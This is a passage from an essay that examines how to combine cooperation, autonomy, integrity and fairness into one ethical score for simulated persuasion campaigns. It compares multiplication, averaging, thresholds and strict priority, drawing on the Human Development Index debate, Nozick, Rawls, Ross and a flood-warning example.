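Four of the five methods favour the rules, but each result depends on a further choice, such as how much weight to give cooperation. The product gives cooperation the same importance as each ethical criterion. Someone who cares more about cooperation could raise its score to a power *k* before multiplying. Cooperation scores 0.770 with rules and 0.873 without, while the three ethical scores multiply to 0.962 with rules and 0.738 without. The two outcomes therefore tie when (0.873 / 0.770)ᵏ = 0.962 / 0.738, or when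 *k* is about 2.1. If *k* is larger, the campaigns without rules score higher. They also have the higher average if cooperation gets more than about 45% of the weight, compared with 25% when all four criteria count equally.

If we use minimums, the winner depends on where we set them, so anyone who set them after seeing the results could pick the winner. At any minimum up to 0.867, all three of the study's selectors qualify, and the one without rules wins because it produced the most cooperation. Between 0.867 and 0.960, that selector no longer qualifies, and the one with rules but no penalty wins with a cooperation rate of 0.802. Between 0.960 and 0.982, only the selector with rules and a penalty qualifies, and above 0.982 none does.

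If the criteria are ranked in strict order, a difference of 0.001 on the first outweighs any difference on the others. With autonomy first, sending no campaigns ranks above every campaign in the study because it leaves autonomy at 1. It would still rank above them if only one agent in ten cooperated without a campaign.

The worst-component rule assumes that 0.77 on one scale is as bad as 0.77 on another. The March autonomy scale makes this doubtful. The program capped exposure at 5 and susceptibility averaged 0.55, so autonomy would be about 0.5 (1 − 0.18 × 5 × 0.55) even if every agent had the maximum exposure. If we stretch the scale so that this floor counts as 0, autonomy without rules falls from 0.867 to 0.73, which is below 0.770. The worst-component rule then favours the rules as well. Stretching the cooperation scale could reverse the result again.

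### Does multiplying prevent trade-offs?

De Curtò and de Zarzà multiply the four components because they regard them as "non-substitutable". They think a failure on any one should collapse the score, which adding the components can't ensure.

There is a good argument for multiplying the scores instead of averaging them when one of them is zero. Suppose one population scores 0.7 on everything, while another has perfect cooperation, autonomy and fairness but an integrity of 0, because every message it receives is a lie. The averages are 0.70 and 0.75, so averaging favours the population that hears only lies. The products are 0.24 and 0, so multiplying favours the other one.

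When components are multiplied and none is near zero, however, a high value on one can easily make up for a low value on another. Take two populations with equal integrity and fairness. The first has cooperation of 0.95 and autonomy of 0.80, which multiply to 0.760. The second has cooperation of 0.77 and autonomy of 0.985, which multiply to 0.758. The first scores slightly higher despite having 18.5 points less autonomy, because it has 18 points more cooperation. Halving one component always cancels out doubling another. Only values near zero act as a veto, and autonomy in the March model could hardly fall below 0.5, so it could not realistically have acted as one.

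The veto also applies to cooperation itself. A village of free, honest and fair-minded people who never do anything together scores 0, the same as a village that cooperates entirely because of lies. That may suit a score for ethical cooperation, but it means a low score isn't evidence of unethical treatment.

Multiplication also makes the value of autonomy relative to cooperation vary between populations. For small changes, a point of autonomy is worth *C/A* points of cooperation, where *C* and *A* are the current levels. In the March population without rules, that is about one point. In a population with cooperation of 0.10 and autonomy of 0.90, it is about a ninth of a point, so a campaigner could take away nine points of autonomy and keep the score level by adding just over one point of cooperation. Autonomy therefore counts for least in the score where people cooperate least, which is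 also where campaigners are most tempted to press them.

### A precedent in the Human Development Index

Economists have argued about the same problem for years. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares countries by the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. UNDP averaged the three until 2010, when it switched to their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Its *Technical Notes* (2025) still use this method. Taking the cube root doesn't change the order of countries, so the index ranks them as the product would.

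UNDP's reasons resembled those for the Ethical Cooperation Score. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) quotes UNDP's explanation that there was "no longer perfect substitutability across dimensions" and that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed. He replies with the example of a country that scores 0.5 on life expectancy, 0.4 on schooling and 0 on income. If its life expectancy score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0.

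Zimbabwe came close to this in 2010, when it had the lowest Human Development Index in the world, at 0.14. The Democratic Republic of Congo was next with 0.24. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, the economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much Zimbabwe would have to improve each component on its own to catch up.

| Component | Zimbabwe in 2010 | Needed to reach 0.24 |
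|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 47 years | 154 years |
| Schooling | 8.2 years | 41 years |
| Income per person | $176 | $240 |

Anand, the source of the $176 figure, also explains the result. The income scale started at $163, so Zimbabwe's income score was only about 0.01, and multiplying by such a small number removes most of the effect of gains in health or schooling. Because the scale is logarithmic, raising income to $240 would multiply the income score by about five. The cube root of five is about 1.7, so the index would rise from 0.14 to 0.24.

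In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2010) points out that a poor country could let its health system collapse and still raise its index with a little economic growth. Anand has a more basic objection to the geometric mean, under which an extra year of life adds less to the index in a poor country than in an otherwise similar rich one. He sees no ethical reason for this difference and recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, under which a year of life counts the same everywhere.

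The average is also flawed, because enough income can make up for any loss of life expectancy. Ravallion doesn't want to return to it. He thinks a different formula could limit substitution without such odd prices, and he attributes Zimbabwe's result partly to the starting point of the income scale. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the alternative he favours has more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings than the official index. A formula can therefore produce sensible-looking country rankings while implying an implausible value for an extra year of life.

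More modestly, Ravallion proposes stating the trade-offs openly. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, UNDP's reports had never explicitly discussed how much income their index treated as equal to a year of life. Anyone who publishes an Ethical Cooperation Score could state how much cooperation makes up for a given loss of autonomy, and show the four components beside the total, because a total can hide large differences. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), countries with low and very high human development score nearly the same (0.62 and 0.61) on a new index of people's relationship with nature, although they have different strengths.

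### Re-scoring the follow-up study

De Curtò and colleagues tested whether the advantage of the rules in their May study depended on multiplication. They rescored the same five runs with other formulas.

| Formula | Score with rules and penalty minus score without rules |
|---|---|
| Product | +0.153 |
| Average | +0.210 |
| Weighted average (cooperation 40%, integrity 30%, autonomy 20%, fairness 10%) | +0.264 |
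| Product without integrity | −0.012 |

The figures support the conclusion that multiplication didn't create the advantage. With rules, integrity was higher by 0.930, cooperation by 0.018 and fairness by 0.009, while autonomy was lower by 0.117. Integrity alone adds about 0.23 to the difference between the averages, and the other three together subtract about 0.02. The formulas agree because integrity differs so much that almost any formula that includes it gives the same ranking.

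De Curtò and colleagues describe dropping integrity as "a normative choice, not a robustness failure". It would be odd to call a score ethical if lying had no effect on it. But they also had to choose how severely to mark down a misleading campaign. When they raised its integrity value from 0 to 0.3, the advantage of the rules fell to 0.111, and at 0.5 it fell to 0.076.

Their figures let us take the analysis further. The three components other than integrity multiply to about 0.163 with rules and 0.175 without, so the advantage of rules disappears if integrity without rules averages about 0.93. In March, misleading campaigns received an integrity score of 0.959. If the May study had kept the March measure, the campaigns without rules would have scored slightly higher, though by too little to mean much. In these studies, the definition of integrity made far more difference than the choice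 between multiplying and averaging.

### Limits, priorities and judgement

Philosophers disagree about whether we should weigh such values against one another. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, the flood-barrier council may not lie to one resident, even to stop someone else from lying to two. If respect for rights were instead a goal to maximise, the council could tell that lie.

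The simulations' bans on misleading claims have this form, because the program rejects a forbidden message before comparing the benefits. A minimum average score does not, because a population can meet it even if some agents have no autonomy. For example, average autonomy in a population of 80 is 0.90 if 72 agents have full autonomy and eight have none. If rights belong to individuals, the high average doesn't justify the eight agents' lack of autonomy.

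Nozick's constraints mainly forbid force, theft and fraud. He would not have added a fairness constraint that requires a particular distribution of benefits, since he thought any distribution is just if people reach it through free exchange from a just starting point. He also left open whether we may violate rights to prevent a catastrophe, the kind of case where we would most want an answer.

Rawls puts his principles of fair division in a strict order. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the rule that inequalities, including those in income and wealth, must benefit the people who have least. A government therefore may not deny some citizens the vote to make everyone richer. It may restrict a liberty only for the sake of liberty, as when a meeting has rules about who speaks next.

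Rawls saw that such an order works only if people can fully satisfy the earlier principles, because otherwise they never reach the later ones. A state can secure the right to vote for everybody and then turn to incomes. But a council told to maximise autonomy, as the simulations measure it, would have no reason to stop cutting messages until it sent none, because every message it doesn't send protects the autonomy score. Strict priority therefore suits a definite requirement such as "print no false figures" better than it suits a score between 0 and 1. Rawls also limited the priority of liberty to societies with reasonably favourable conditions, and accepted that much poorer ones might have to make exceptions.

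Other philosophers reject any fixed order. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them, and that their priority depends on the case. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should break the promise if they are needed at a road accident, but not if they would only save a stranger a minor inconvenience. Rawls objected that this leaves people who weigh duties differently with no way to settle their dispute. Ross's defenders can answer that the two sides can still give reasons in a particular case, and that with a formula they would still disagree about the weights, only less visibly.

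Ruth Chang doubts that we can always place two options on one scale. Suppose a resident can't say whether a slow consultation that persuades 60% of households to pay is better or worse than a quick appeal that persuades 75%. If the two were equal, one more percentage point for the appeal should make it better. If she still can't say which is better after that change, the two were not equal. Chang says that such options are on a par. A single score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A critic would say that one option is better and the resident doesn't know which. On either view, a score reported to three decimal places is more precise than her judgement.

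### An accurate but frightening warning

Suppose the river will overflow in six hours, and 1,000 people live in its path. The council can send a calm notice advising them to consider moving to higher ground. Or it can tell them that water will reach their ground-floor ceilings by midnight and that anyone who stays may drown, and include a photograph of the last flood. Every word of the second message is true, and the photograph is typical. Leaving is partly cooperative, because people who stay endanger rescuers.

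Suppose the calm notice persuades 600 of 1,000 people to leave, the frightening one persuades 900, and 2% of those who stay would die. Eight people would die after the calm notice and two after the frightening one. Yet the rules in both simulations would reject the frightening notice, because they forbid appeals to fear whether or not the claims are true. Its urgency might also exceed the limit on intensity.

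We can't tell from the simulations what would be lost by banning fear campaigns. In the May study, the language model's instructions didn't list fear as a theme, and the only fear campaign the experimenters added was also misleading. When de Curtò and colleagues compared selectors on 2,000 artificial sets of candidates, the selector without rules chose fear 63.3% of the time and misleading claims equally often, because these were the same messages. A ban on misleading claims alone would have stopped all of them.

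The five rules for combining scores lead to different conclusions about the warning if we count fear as a loss of autonomy. Suppose autonomy is 0.98 with the calm notice and 0.85 with the frightening one, while integrity and fairness are 1 for both.

| Rule | Calm notice | Frightening warning | Better message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.59 | 0.77 | Warning |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.94 | Warning |
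| Worst component | 0.60 | 0.85 | Warning |
| Minimum of 0.90 | Passes | Fails on autonomy | Calm notice |
| Strict order, autonomy first | 0.98 | 0.85 | Calm notice |

The two rules that seem to protect people best would lead to six more deaths here. But 0.85 is hard to defend, because on Noggle's account of manipulation, fear that matches the danger isn't a fault in anyone's thinking. If both messages get the same autonomy score and cooperation breaks the tie under the strict order, none of the five rules favours the calm notice. The apparent conflict between autonomy and safety came from treating all fear as pressure.

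The philosophical views don't support the ban either. The council hasn't forced or deceived anyone, so it has respected Nozick's constraints. It hasn't restricted any of Rawls's basic liberties, since people can still stay at home. Ross's duties to prevent harm and to be truthful both favour sending the warning.

The criteria would conflict if the chance of a flood were only 30%. Suppose 700 people leave if the official says so, and 900 leave if she claims that the flood is certain. The expected number of deaths is 300 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 1.8 with the truth and 0.6 with the lie, so lying saves 1.2 lives on average. But there is a 70% chance that there will be no flood, and people may then believe the next warning less. If only 500 leave at the next 30% warning, expected deaths rise from 1.8 to 3. Given the chance of a false alarm, the lie would then lead to an average of 0.84 more deaths at each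 later warning, so two such warnings would more than cancel its benefit.

That calculation depends on there being a second and a third warning. If the official were about to retire and the town were about to move to higher ground, the lie would save lives without reducing future trust. Nozick would still rule it out unless the danger amounted to a catastrophe. Ross would weigh the duty of truthfulness against the 1.2 lives, and people who share his view could reasonably reach either conclusion. The product with the May measure of integrity gives the lie a score of 0, even if it saved a thousand lives. A veto that strong is easier to defend for a council that sends warnings every year than for a single emergency.

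A more careful rule would forbid false claims, and would forbid appeals to fear only when the fear exceeds the danger. The main argument for the blanket ban is that a program can apply it easily, whereas a person has to judge whether fear is proportionate. Officials are poor judges of their own warnings, because the public blames them more for deaths than for false alarms. They could publish the forecast with each warning so that others can compare them, and an independent reviewer could check the record each year. A council that uses software to write its monthly requests for €10 could keep the blanket ban for those requests with little loss, and exempt emergency warnings that a forecaster has approved.
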